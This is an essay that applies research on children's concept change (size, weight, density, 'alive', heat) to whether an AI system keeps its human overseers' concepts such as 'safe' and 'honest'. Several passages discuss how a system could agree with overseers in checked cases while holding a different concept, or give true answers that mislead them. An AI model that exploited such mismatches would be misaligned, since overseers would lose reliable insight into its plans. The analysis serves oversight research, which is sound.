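# Whether a stronger mind's concepts include those of a weaker overseer

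## What it means for one mind's concepts to include another's

People who supervise an AI system question it in human terms, asking, for example, whether a plan is safe or an answer was honest. To reply usefully, the system needs its own concept that matches "safe" or "honest", or at least a way to work out how the person asking would apply the word. This need is easy to overlook when the system is no more capable than its supervisors, because they can check the plan themselves. Once the system does things they cannot follow, they depend on its answers, and it matters whether it kept the human concepts as its abilities grew past theirs. If it kept them and added others, it can in principle put what it knows, or a good part of it, into human terms. If it instead categorizes the world differently, it may have nothing that corresponds to what its supervisors mean by "safe".

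The best-studied case of a weaker mind growing into a stronger one is a child becoming an adult, and psychologists have argued for decades over whether adults still have the concepts they started with. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) connects child development to AI alignment with an example about juice. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult may therefore disagree about how to divide the juice fairly, even if both want to be fair. Rane and colleagues conclude that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The child is in the position of an overseer, the person or system that evaluates a more capable system's work. If the child complains that equal amounts in the two glasses are unfair, the complaint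 is sincere but mistaken, and pouring more carefully will not settle it.

### Concepts in people and in AI models

A concept is a mental or computational unit that groups cases together and supports inferences about them. Someone with the concept *dog* can tell dogs from cats, and also expects an unfamiliar dog to bark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default position in cognitive science. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey shares this view, and her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) calls concepts "the units of thought". Concepts usually depend on other concepts. Density is weight divided by volume, so a person needs some understanding of weight and volume to understand density well. A set of concepts that get their meaning partly from such links is a conceptual system. Researchers in AI alignment,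 the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use the word "ontology" for the set of concepts a system uses to model the world.

The nearest thing to a concept in an AI model is a feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks some property of its input. A neural network's state at any point in its computation is a long list of numbers, and many properties seem to correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) cite a direction for refusal. The model refused far fewer requests when researchers removed this direction and more when they added it. Features can also take other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. They can overlap, which lets a network hold more features than it has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, which *Probing for Representation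 Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) puts in mathematical form, the network's representation of an input is the sum of its representations of the separate concepts in it. Anyone can mark off an arbitrary region of possible states and call it a property, but Pierucci and colleagues call a pattern a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation.

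### Different concepts or different beliefs

A stronger mind will obviously hold different beliefs from a weaker one, but it is harder to establish that it also has different concepts. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, illustrates the difficulty with an anecdote. Carey had said in a talk that preschool children have a different concept of *baby* from adults. A listener, Barbara Dosher, doubted it and asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they do, and that dogs have baby dogs and cows have baby cows. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that they have "short worms". He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures that have to look after them. When his mother pressed him, he allowed that you could call short worms babies, but said that you might then as well talk about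 baby rocks.

The boy might have had a false belief about worms. Two people can disagree about what worms do while meaning the same thing by "baby". Or his concept of a baby might have had no connection to reproduction, in which case he meant something else even when he correctly said that dogs have baby dogs. Carey grants that the story fits either reading. To decide between them, one has to map the surrounding concepts and see which inferences the child draws.

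The same problem comes up in the history of science. The Academy of Florence, a group of seventeenth-century experimenters, wrote of a single "degree of heat" where modern physics has heat and temperature. Carey takes the role that the word played in the Academy's theory as good evidence that the experimenters had one merged concept. Carey and a colleague, Marianne Wiser, found that the experimenters' heat had features of both modern quantities, and that they never measured the two separately or asked how one related to the other. Carey and Wiser therefore rejected two other explanations, that the experimenters lacked one of the modern concepts and that they had both but wrongly believed the two quantities always rise together.

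In the worm story, mother and son agreed about pigeons, dogs, cows and cats, and she would not have noticed any difference without the question about worms. This is worrying for an overseer, because an AI system could likewise agree with them about "safe" in every case anyone has thought to check and still have a different concept of it.

### Four things that can happen to a concept

Psychologists use the term "conceptual change" for development in which a child's concepts themselves change, as opposed to the child learning new beliefs that use the old concepts. But development does not always change a concept, and when it does, the earlier one may remain. We can distinguish four outcomes.

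In the simplest case, addition, new knowledge joins the old without replacing it. *Science and Core Knowledge* (Carey and Spelke, 1996) describes infants' understanding of physical objects this way. Infants a few months old already expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path and to affect other objects only by touching them. Later learning about objects adds to these expectations without overturning them.

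Differentiation is the splitting of one concept into two or more that the earlier system did not separate. Its consequences depend on whether the original concept survives. A two-year-old who does not distinguish collies from poodles may learn the breeds and go on using *dog* as before. The Florentine "degree of heat", which combined heat and temperature, did not survive. Heat adds when two cups of water are combined, but temperature averages, so a cup at 80 degrees Fahrenheit poured into a cup at 100 gives water at 90. Modern physics has no term that covers both quantities and no use for one. Carey argues from a long series of experiments that children separate weight from density in this second way, giving up the undifferentiated concept. Differentiation often occurs alongside the reverse process, coalescence. Preschool children treat animals and plants as wholly different sorts of thing,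 but by about the age of ten they group both under *living thing*.

Coexistence means that an earlier concept or theory survives in a mind alongside a later one that contradicts it. A student who has passed college mechanics may still picture a thrown ball as carrying an internal force that gradually runs out. In replacement, the earlier concept ceases to exist. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* compares this traditional picture to remodelling a house, which erases the footprint of the original layout. In *Bundles of Contradiction*, Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016) object that all the dominant models of conceptual change, including Carey's account of differentiation, assume replacement, when concepts sometimes just proliferate.

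These outcomes apply to single concepts, not whole minds, so one person can show all four. They also overlap. According to Carey and Spelke, infants' expectations about objects persist even in adults who have learned quantum mechanics. This can be classed as addition, because the adult keeps the infant's expectations, or as coexistence, because the adult has also learned physics that contradicts them.

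### When two systems are incommensurable

Two conceptual systems are incommensurable when central terms of one cannot be defined in the terms of the other. Carey takes this idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and uses its local form, in which the mismatch affects a cluster of connected concepts while the two systems still share much else.

Her main example is phlogiston, a "principle" that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. A modern reader of Joseph Priestley can often work out what he was handling. In a recipe, "dephlogisticated air" is oxygen, or air enriched with oxygen. But if the reader replaces each use of such terms with whichever modern phrase fits there, the text as a whole stops making sense. Priestley thought that everything dephlogisticated shared an essential property, and the modernized text gives no reason for mentioning these substances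 together. To follow him, the reader has to learn his language, as historians do. So people can learn to understand an incommensurable system, but they cannot translate between two such systems and leave both vocabularies unchanged.

Carey discusses an objection that is very close to the question about AI. The child's language may be merely a subset of the adult's, so that the adult can say everything the child can, but not the reverse. If it were more than a subset, the objector argues, preschoolers should have a word like "phlogiston" for which adults have no equivalent. Carey concedes that she knows of none, which is unsurprising because children learn their words from adults. But she replies that concepts can be incommensurable without such a word. She holds that Newton's mechanics and Einstein's are incommensurable because their core concepts connect to each other differently, even though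 every term in Newton's has an equivalent in Einstein's. This reply leaves open the possibility that children's concepts are incommensurable with adults', but doesn't show that any child's actually are. For that, Carey relies on her studies of children's biology and physics. The reply also means that a mismatch between child and adult will be hard to spot because both use the same words, as will a mismatch between people and an AI system that has learned its English from them.

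### Three claims inside "superset"

The statement that a stronger mind's concepts are a superset of a weaker mind's combines at least three claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

A weaker mind's concept is recoverable when the stronger mind's concepts determine, in each case, whether it applies. An adult can predict which glass a child will say holds more, because the child picks the one in which the juice stands higher. A concept is in use when a mind relies on it in its own predictions and decisions, rather than just being able to represent it. An adult sharing out juice ignores the child's concept of "more". Recovering a concept also doesn't make the weaker mind's inferences from it true. The child infers that whoever gets the tall glass gets more to drink, which is false even if the adult can say exactly which glass the child means.

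Each of these matters to an overseer. If "safe" is not recoverable from the system's concepts, the system can give the right answer only by luck. If "safe" is recoverable but not in use, the system can answer when asked but makes its plans without using the concept. The inferences matter because people ask whether something is safe in order to conclude something else, usually that they can let it go ahead. A system might apply "safe" exactly as the overseer would, but in circumstances where "safe" no longer implies "go ahead", and its correct answer would then mislead the overseer. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes a technical version of this problem, in which a concept found by a machine can imply relations among familiar human concepts that contradict the ones people expect. The paper's theory assumes a simple linear model, and its remedy is to reorganise the human concepts.

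Some writers on AI risk doubt even recoverability. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case in which nobody can faithfully and robustly translate human concepts into an AI's internal ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. A concept with such a long translation is still strictly recoverable, because the stronger mind's concepts determine whether it applies in each case, but this would not help in practice.

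### Four blocks

A small example with numbers shows how the claims separate. Someone picks one of four blocks at random, each equally likely.

| Block | Volume (cubic cm) | Weight (g) | Density (g per cubic cm) | "Heavy" to the child | Over 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wood | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | no | no |
| Large wood | 200 | 120 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Small steel | 10 | 78 | 7.8 | yes | no |
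| Large steel | 200 | 1,560 | 7.8 | yes | yes |

Imagine a child who merges weight and density into one notion of heaviness. The large wooden block is heavy because it weighs down the hand, and the small steel one because it is so heavy for its size, but the child does not separate the two reasons. Everything except the small wooden block is "heavy". (This is an invented child, for illustration, and not a model of how real children judge blocks.)

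An adult who tracks both weight and density can reproduce the child's grouping exactly by calling a block "heavy" if it weighs over 100 grams or is denser than water. But the adult has no use for this concept, because whether a shelf will hold the block depends on its weight, and whether the block will float depends on its density. The concept also leads to false inferences. If the child watches the steel blocks sink and concludes that heavy things sink, the large wooden block is a counterexample, because it is "heavy" but floats. Carey reports that real students who have not yet separated weight from density have this same problem and cannot formulate a generalisation about what sinks and what floats.

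But the adult's rule has an "or" where the child sees a single property. The rule classifies every block correctly without capturing what the child means, much as the modern phrases identify Priestley's gases but don't convey his theory. Recoverability is therefore weaker than translation. One mind can predict every verdict of another even when their conceptual systems are incommensurable in Carey's sense.

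Now take a mind that tracks only density. It may be excellent at telling materials apart and predicting what floats, and it does both better than the child. But it can't tell whether the block weighs over 100 grams. If the density is 0.6, the block is one of the two wooden ones, and one of those is over the limit and the other under. If the density is 7.8, the same is true of the two steel blocks. The odds are even in both cases, so the mind has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. It would have been just as uncertain with no information about the block. It can reduce that uncertainty only by measuring the block's weight or volume, not by thinking more.

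The density-only mind does better with the child's "heavy". Steel is always heavy, so uncertainty remains only for wood, and the average uncertainty is half a bit. How much of a weaker mind's concept a stronger mind can recover is therefore a matter of degree that varies by concept, and information theory provides a general way to measure it.

### Two diagrams

Researchers have drawn the relation between human and machine concepts in two ways that look incompatible. One drawing comes from a 2022 talk by Been Kim, who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The talk's abstract, *Beyond interpretability* (ICLR), calls for a language that would let people learn from AI. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the drawing, which has two partly overlapping circles, H for humans and M for machines. The overlap contains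 what both have, H − M what only people have, and M − H what only machines have. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim placed in M − H move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Kim placed in H − M a value that people care about and machines have no vocabulary to express. H − M is the region that should most worry an overseer who asks "is it honest?"

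The overlap is also open to doubt. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that careful inspection would reveal differences between the concepts people and machines seem to share. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in a language model, a single unit whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably when explaining the circles. That does little harm in chess, but it makes lacking a concept harder to distinguish from lacking a belief.

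In the other drawing, by Pierucci and colleagues, the human space H lies wholly inside the model's space M by definition. M contains the distinctions that a given model represents and uses, and H contains only those members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The drawing is therefore not evidence that AI models have all our concepts. It would look the same for a model with no concept of honesty, because, as Pierucci and colleagues write, human concepts that a model does not represent "fall outside this diagram". They take no position on whether a model can capture everything that people distinguish. They are interested in the rest of M, the distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

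Neither drawing clearly shows where to put a concept that a mind could reconstruct but never uses. The child's "heavy" would fall outside the adult's circle by Pierucci and colleagues' definition, because the adult does not use it. On Kim's diagram it could go in the overlap or in the weaker mind's own region, depending on whether a circle holds everything a mind can work out or only what it relies on. The concept "over 100 grams" is outside the circle of the mind that tracks only density on either reading.

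## Cases where children's concepts seem to be replaced

The imaginary child in the four-block example applied "heavy" by a fixed rule that an adult could easily work out. It is harder to work out how real children use the word. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) made the most thorough attempt in *On differentiation*. They tested 78 children aged three to nine in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out whether young children have a single concept where adults have two.

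Wrong answers alone can't show whether a child has separate concepts of size and weight. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that when young children try to make a clay ball weigh the same as a wax ball, they make it the same size. These children may not have separated size from weight, or they may have had two distinct concepts and believed that bigger objects always weigh more. Smith and colleagues point out that Piaget and Inhelder described the children in both ways, although the descriptions are incompatible.

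### Size and weight

Smith and colleagues therefore started with tasks so simple that a false belief about size and weight would not interfere. In one, children predicted which cubes would fit inside a plastic box. In another, they predicted which cubes would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. Some cubes were large but light, such as a Styrofoam one, and some were small but heavy, such as a steel one. A child who had merged the concepts of size and weight should have made mistakes with these cubes.

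The children made only 11 mistakes in 624 predictions about the box. The bridge was harder, but they made fewer mistakes on the cubes whose size and weight conflicted (10 per cent) than on the others (14 per cent). When they held two cylinders and said which was heavier, 89 per cent of their mistakes were judgements that the weights were equal, which suggests that they were poor at feeling differences in weight.

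Yet the same children repeated Piaget and Inhelder's error. When they had to pick an aluminium block that would weigh the same as a steel one, without lifting them, children under eight chose the block of equal size more often than chance. They evidently had separate concepts of size and weight, and a rough belief that size is a guide to weight. This method can therefore provide evidence against a merged concept, which makes it more credible when it provides evidence for one.

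### Weight and density

Smith and colleagues tested children's understanding of density with steel and aluminium. They used several pairs of equal-sized pieces to show each child that steel is heavier for its size. Then they covered ten new blocks in yellow paper and had the child sort them, one at a time, into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". A child who sorted by weight alone would make mistakes, because the two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams, while the two largest aluminium blocks weighed 263 and 300 grams.

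A child who sorts by weight calls every block above a certain weight steel, while a child who sorts by density gets every block right. Many children did neither, and some put the 72-gram steel block in the steel family but the 148-gram steel block with the aluminium. No weight cut-off could produce that result, so these children must have allowed for the small size of the 72-gram block but not for the size of the 148-gram one. Among three- and four-year-olds, 61 per cent sorted by weight. Half of the five-year-olds and 58 per cent of the six- and seven-year-olds mixed weight with heaviness for size. Sorting by density became the most common pattern only at ages eight and nine, when half the children did it.

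Two more tasks followed. In one, the child held a large aluminium block and a small steel block, both covered, and said which was steel. In the other, the child held pairs of uncovered wood, aluminium and brass cylinders and said whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". The table combines each child's results on all three tasks.

| Age | Children | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight mixed with heaviness for size | Density distinct from weight |
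|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The trend with age is clear, but less tidy than in the paper's summary. Half of the three- and four-year-olds took size into account at some point, although according to the summary children of that age have no concept of density at all. Smith and colleagues also compared children of different ages rather than following any child from one stage to the next.

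Children's ideas about matter changed over the same years. In interviews with smaller groups from the sample, nearly all the children, even at four, knew that a paper cup cut into pieces is still paper but no longer a cup. But three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, while three quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. The experimenters also kept halving a lump of clay and a lighter lump of playdough of the same size. Half of the oldest children said the clay would always be heavier, and none of the four-year-olds did.

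Smith and colleagues conclude that younger children think of weight as what the hand feels, and understand "steel is heavy" as a statement about objects, like "tables are heavy". Older children think that every bit of matter has weight, so they can also think of heaviness for size as a property of a material.

### One concept or two

As with the Florentines and heat, there are three possible explanations when a child calls a big aluminium block steel. The child might lack the concept of weight or of density, have both and wrongly believe that they rise and fall together, or have a single concept that contains both. Merging the two is understandable because "heavy" always needs a standard of comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone without being a heavy object, and a box can be heavy for a child and light for an adult. "Heavy for its size" is just another standard until the child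 has a reason to single it out.

Each possibility predicts different errors. A child without a concept of density should never adjust for size. A child with separate concepts of weight and density should keep them apart when a task clearly calls for one, as the children did with size and weight. A child with a merged concept should switch unsystematically between heaviness and heaviness for size, depending on what the situation brings to mind.

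The children who mixed the two when sorting behaved as if they had a merged concept. When they placed a misleading block correctly, they had usually just handled a block of similar size in the other metal, on average 1.8 blocks earlier. The average was 3.1 for the misleading blocks they got wrong. The gap made no difference among children who sorted by weight alone.

If children have a merged concept of weight and density, density should also affect their judgements of weight, but the evidence for this is thinner. When asked which of two cylinders was heavier, eleven children sometimes wrongly chose the denser one. Eight of them had also mixed weight and density in the other tasks, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session, which Smith and colleagues think had brought heaviness for size to mind. An illusion could also explain the errors, because the smaller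 of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, even to adults. Smith and colleagues report that adults did not find the cylinders the children misjudged especially close in weight. This counts against the illusion as the whole explanation, but children may feel it more strongly.

Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden (2010), in *Situated Naïve Physics*, object to inferring concepts from errors at all. They asked 58 children and 21 adults whether painted cubes would sink or float, without putting any in water. The sinkers were four times as dense as the floaters. When people judged the cubes singly, so that density was the most noticeable difference across the set, they were right 75 per cent of the time. When the same cubes were shown in pairs, where weight was uninformative or misleading, accuracy fell to 66 per cent. In another experiment, four- and five-year-olds who saw only single cubes scored 70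 per cent, while two- and three-year-olds did no better than guessing. Kloos and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how noticeable density is in the task, and that it is pointless to ask which task reveals a child's "real" competence.

Their strongest evidence against Smith and colleagues is that adults also did worse with pairs. Adults presumably have separate concepts of weight and density, so doing worse when weight becomes more noticeable can't by itself show that someone lacks them. But a merged concept would also make children's judgments depend on context, as they did in the sorting task. And a child can succeed at a sinking and floating task by feeling that a cube is heavy for its size, without thinking of density as a property of materials. How noticeable weight is doesn't explain why younger children say that Styrofoam weighs nothing, or why only the eight- and nine-year-olds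 did better when they could see what the cylinders were made of. The case for a merged concept therefore rests on the children's beliefs about matter as much as on their sorting.

### "Alive" and "dead"

Carey's other case, set out at length in a 1985 book, concerns living things. Piaget had found that children under six or seven say that things like the sun, cars, bicycles and the wind are alive. Carey argues that the children are answering a different question from the one the adult has in mind, rather than expressing a false belief about cars.

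When researchers ask preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, they mention George Washington, a grandfather, monsters, fairies or pictures, but not tables and chairs. In 1940 the psychologists Russell and Dennis asked children whether a car was "alive or dead", which sounds odd to an adult because a car can't die. The children's answers were indistinguishable from those of children asked whether it was "alive or not alive". Carey infers that preschoolers use "not alive" for everything dead, inanimate, imaginary or absent, and don't separate these.

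Carey's daughter Eliza gives an example of thinking with such a concept. At about three and a half, she said her toy bear was dead, denied that it had ever been alive, and decided it was "in between alive and dead". A little later she found it funny that you can see statues even though they aren't alive, because her grandfather was dead and you couldn't see him. Carey explained that people are alive and then die, whereas chairs are never alive and so can't die. Eliza took tables and chairs as more examples of the same puzzle, since they weren't alive either and you could see them too.

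By about ten, children think of death as the breakdown of a body. One child told an interviewer that the heart stops, the blood stops circulating and you stop breathing, "and that's it". They also group animals with plants as living things. *What changes in conceptual change?* (diSessa and Sherin, 1998) describes a test in which Carey told six-year-olds that dogs and flowers both have something called "golgi". Someone with the concept *living thing* would expect other living things to have golgi, but nothing else. The six-year-olds sometimes thought inanimate objects had it too.

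The evidence is of mixed quality. Researchers have replicated Piaget's interviews hundreds of times, but the most revealing conversations are between one child and her mother, whose own theory may have biased her interpretation of what the child meant.

### Heat and temperature

This work on children is modeled on Wiser and Carey's 1983 study of seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters, whose concept of heat merged what we now call heat and temperature. But if one part of that concept, such as the power to make water boil, belongs to modern heat, and another, such as how hot something feels, belongs to modern temperature, why not say that the experimenters had two concepts, only slightly different from ours?

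Smith and colleagues answer that one has to look at what each part was used to explain. The Florentines never used one part to explain some phenomena and the other part to explain others. Joseph Black, the eighteenth-century chemist who separated heat from temperature, did. He asked how much heat it takes to melt snow and at what temperature water freezes, and he stated how the two quantities relate. Melting snow shows why the distinction matters, since it takes in heat without getting any warmer, and a single quantity can't both rise and stay the same.

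On this account, a merged concept is not vague. Kuhn held that an undifferentiated concept is as orderly as any other, whereas Piaget and Inhelder had described children's early concepts as diffuse wholes, different in kind from those of adults. Kuhn thought confusion arises only when people apply such a concept to certain cases, as the experimenters in Florence did. According to Carey and Spelke, these experimenters recognised the contradictions their concept led to but could not resolve them, much like Eliza with her statues.

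The parallel between children and scientists has limits. Historians infer the Florentine experimenters' concept from what they wrote and chose to measure, while psychologists infer the child's from answers to questions that adults devised. Scientists also know they are building theories. Smith and colleagues concede that they do not know what mechanism splits a concept or whether it is the same in children as in scientists.

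### From errors to incommensurability

A merged concept does not by itself make two systems incommensurable. Carey's argument needs several more steps:

1. The child has a concept whose parts adults assign to different concepts, and does not put those parts to separate uses.
2. The adult system has nothing that does the same job. When two blocks are glued together their weights add up and their densities don't, so no one quantity could be both.
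3. The concepts explain one another. Nobody can say what the child means by "not alive" without also explaining what she means by "alive", "animal" and "dead", and each of these differs from the adult version.
4. The adult system also unites things that the child treats as fundamentally different, such as animals and plants, so each system lacks concepts that the other relies on.
5. An adult who replaces the child's words with adult ones must therefore choose different replacements in different sentences, and loses whatever held the child's thoughts together.

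Eliza's remark about statues illustrates the last step. If "aren't alive" means "are inanimate", the remark becomes "statues are inanimate but you can still see them", which isn't puzzling. If it means "are dead", the remark is still puzzling, but then Eliza must believe that statues have died. She was puzzled because, to her, the statue and her grandfather were in the same condition, and adults have no word for that condition.

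The weight study supports less of this argument than the biological study does. Smith and colleagues document a split between weight and density and a new understanding of materials, but no merger like that of animals and plants. Carey counts both cases as incommensurable, although she says incommensurability arises when splits and mergers happen together.

Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, accepts the observations about living things but rejects the conclusion that children's and adults' concepts are incommensurable. For "baby" and "animal", Khalidi would say the child has the adult concept and some false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have no babies. For "alive", Khalidi suggests that the child uses the word for a different adult concept, *active*, so a child who calls the sun alive thinks it is active. Only "dead" seems to need a newly coined word, and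 one new word among many shared ones does not make two systems incommensurable.

Khalidi has two further reasons for resisting Carey's view. First, if the boy and his mother only partly share the concept *baby*, they don't quite disagree about worms, and we have no logic for partial contradiction. Second, if a whole cluster of concepts changes at once, it is hard to explain how a child gets from the old system to the new one, which Carey's theory of learning is meant to explain.

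"Active" does not fit the evidence well. "Statues aren't active but you can still see them" is no more puzzling than the version with "inanimate". Preschoolers also list monsters and fairies as not alive, though both are active in the stories children hear. Khalidi's reading works better for "baby", where Carey's anecdote fits a false belief just as well.

A study of people with Williams syndrome, a rare condition that impairs analytic reasoning but spares many linguistic abilities, is some evidence against the more general claim that children mostly gain and lose beliefs while their concepts stay the same. In *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, Johnson and Carey used the syndrome to separate learning facts from changing concepts. Carey and Spelke report that the ten adolescents and adults in the study knew about as many facts about animals as a typical young adolescent.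 Yet none of them had gone through the reorganisation that other children complete by about ten, and they still understood life as preschoolers do. If development consisted only of accumulating beliefs, knowing so many facts should have changed their understanding more. Khalidi could reply that these people lacked particular beliefs about how bodies work. Ten people with an unusual condition are also a narrow basis for a general claim.

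Part of the dispute is about the word "concept". Carey means a representation in the child's head, which can differ from an adult's by degrees. Khalidi means something we attribute to people to make sense of them, and counts a concept as shared whenever we use our own word to interpret theirs. They disagree less on the practical question, since both accept that adults have no existing word for what the child means by "dead" but can introduce one. The wider argument was still going in 2011, when Carey replied to critics in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*. She noted that some doubted whether development contains any conceptual discontinuities, while others thought them much more common than she had claimed.

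### Whole concepts or smaller pieces

diSessa and Sherin raise a more basic doubt. They consider Carey's work among the best in the field, but ask how she knows a concept when she sees one. People can decide whether something is alive, and we have a phrase for what they are deciding, but it doesn't follow that a single mental structure does the deciding. They also suspect that knowing what a dog is may be a very different thing from understanding force or number. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, describes concepts as units of mental representation roughly equivalent to a single word. This is unlikely to satisfy them. Children learn many words a week, so if every word stood for a concept, acquiring a new concept would be routine, and it could not explain why some learning is so hard.

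DiSessa and Sherin want to replace the all-purpose "concept" with several more precise notions. One is the "coordination class", a systematic collection of strategies for reading a certain kind of information from the world. The proposal fits diSessa's broader view, "knowledge in pieces", which holds that novices have many small intuitions, each tied to certain situations, such as the idea that more effort brings more result. On this view, learning physics reorganises these pieces and changes when people rely on them, but discards few of them. An engineer who thinks of a higher voltage as pushing harder, and so driving more current, is still using the intuition about effort.

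Knowledge in pieces accounts well for the unevenness of the density results. Smith and colleagues suggest that children who had just handled a block of similar size reasoned roughly that the sizes were equal, this one was much heavier, and so it must be steel. This small, local strategy works without any general concept of density, and a metallurgist could use it too. Knowledge in pieces also accounts for 11 children who mostly judged the visible cylinders perfectly but went by weight when yellow paper hid the metal.

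Replacement better explains why children's ideas about different things change together. A child who picks up strategies one at a time has no particular reason to change her mind about Styrofoam at about the age when she starts sorting steel correctly. Smith and colleagues found one such link within their interviews. Six children took "made of" to mean "built from", and so said, for example, that shadows are made of people. When asked why a cut-up paper cup is still paper, five of the six could explain it only by its look or feel, or could not explain it at all. The same was true of only three of the 16 children who understood what it means for an object to consist of a material. But older children do better on both questions, so age alone could produce the link. Smith and colleagues also grant that the changes do not all happen together in any one child.

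These studies also do not show whether children lose the merged concept of weight and density or merely stop using it, because the tasks recorded only what eight- and nine-year-olds relied on. Physics does not use this merged concept, but a person who has learned physics may still have it.

### Learning a child's language

Modern readers of Priestley can learn his language even though they cannot translate it in Kuhn's narrow sense of "translate". As Khalidi explains it, Kuhn meant a nearly mechanical procedure, using a manual that matches each sentence in one language to a sentence in the other. People who learn a second language don't need a manual, because they pick up its terms together, by seeing how speakers use them.

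Carey thinks psychologists do the same with children. They learn how a child uses "alive", "dead" and "animal", and then teach the usage to other adults with what Kuhn called a translator's gloss. One such gloss is Carey's statement that the child's "not alive" covers the dead, the inanimate, the imaginary and the absent. An English speaker who learns the child's term this way adds it to their English. Khalidi remarks that Carey has thereby explained much about the child's concepts in ordinary adult words.

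The stronger mind still has to learn the weaker mind's concepts. Although the researchers had once been preschoolers, they needed experiments to do this. They could run the experiments because they had so much in common with the children, who could see and lift the same blocks and used mostly the same words in the same way.

They also did not learn a complete rule for "heavy". To predict how a five-year-old will sort a steel block, an adult needs to know its weight and size, and also which blocks the child handled just before. An adult who knew everything about the physical world but nothing about the child therefore could not meet the strict standard of recovering this child's "heavy" case by case.

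Explaining adult concepts to children was harder still. Carey understood Eliza's puzzle and gave her a true and simple answer, but Eliza fitted it into the concept that had caused the puzzle. An AI system could likewise give its overseers a true answer in words they all know and leave them no better informed. Even adults were slow to understand the children. Piaget published his interviews about what is alive in 1929, and psychologists repeated them for more than half a century before Carey argued that the children had been answering a different question.

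## What adults keep of their childhood concepts

The block-sorting tests didn't show whether older children had lost the merged concept of weight and density or had only stopped using it. Asking adults doesn't settle this kind of question either, because an educated adult will say that plants are alive and the sun isn't, even if they still have some of the concepts they had at four. So psychologists have looked for signs that childhood ideas still interfere when adults have to answer quickly.

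### Timing true-or-false answers

The statements "the moon revolves around the Earth" and "the Earth revolves around the sun" are both true, share a verb, and are about equally long. But young children tend to believe that the sun circles the Earth, so only the first statement fits their theory. If adults have lost that theory, they should confirm both statements equally easily. If they still have it, they should take longer over the second statement or get it wrong more often, because the theory suggests the wrong answer.

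Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, wrote 200 statements on this principle, four for each of five concepts in ten domains. In both science and the child's theory, rocks are composed of matter and numbers are not. The two differ on air, which seems like empty space, and on fire, which a child can see and feel. We can call the statements about rocks and numbers intuitive and those about air and fire counterintuitive. Half of each kind are true, so nobody can do well by favouring one answer.

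The 2011 report covers 65 students, and a fuller 2012 paper covers 150 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles. According to Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction*, the 150 were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements in all ten domains. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reported an average delay of almost half a second. The figures by domain below are for the 65 students.

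| Domain | Intuitive statements correct | Counterintuitive statements correct | Extra time for counterintuitive statements (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 |
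| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |

The students' mistakes are weaker evidence than their delays. On counterintuitive statements about evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than guessing, and many of them may never have learned the science. If so, their mistakes don't show that an earlier theory survived a later one. Most of the delays remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, and a student who hesitates before correctly saying that the Earth revolves around the sun does know the science.

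Shtulman and Valcarcel also expected more interference from theories that people give up late, such as those about motion, than from theories they give up in early childhood. The gap in accuracy was slightly larger for the late domains, at 23 percentage points against 19. The paper is inconsistent about timing. In the text, the delay is longer for the late domains, but the figures for individual domains average about 0.30 seconds for the late ones and 0.38 for the early ones.

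### Forty years later

Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, compared 104 students with 48 adults whose average age was 65. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the delay on counterintuitive statements averaged 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 for the older adults. If old theories faded with disuse, the older adults should have had the shorter delay.

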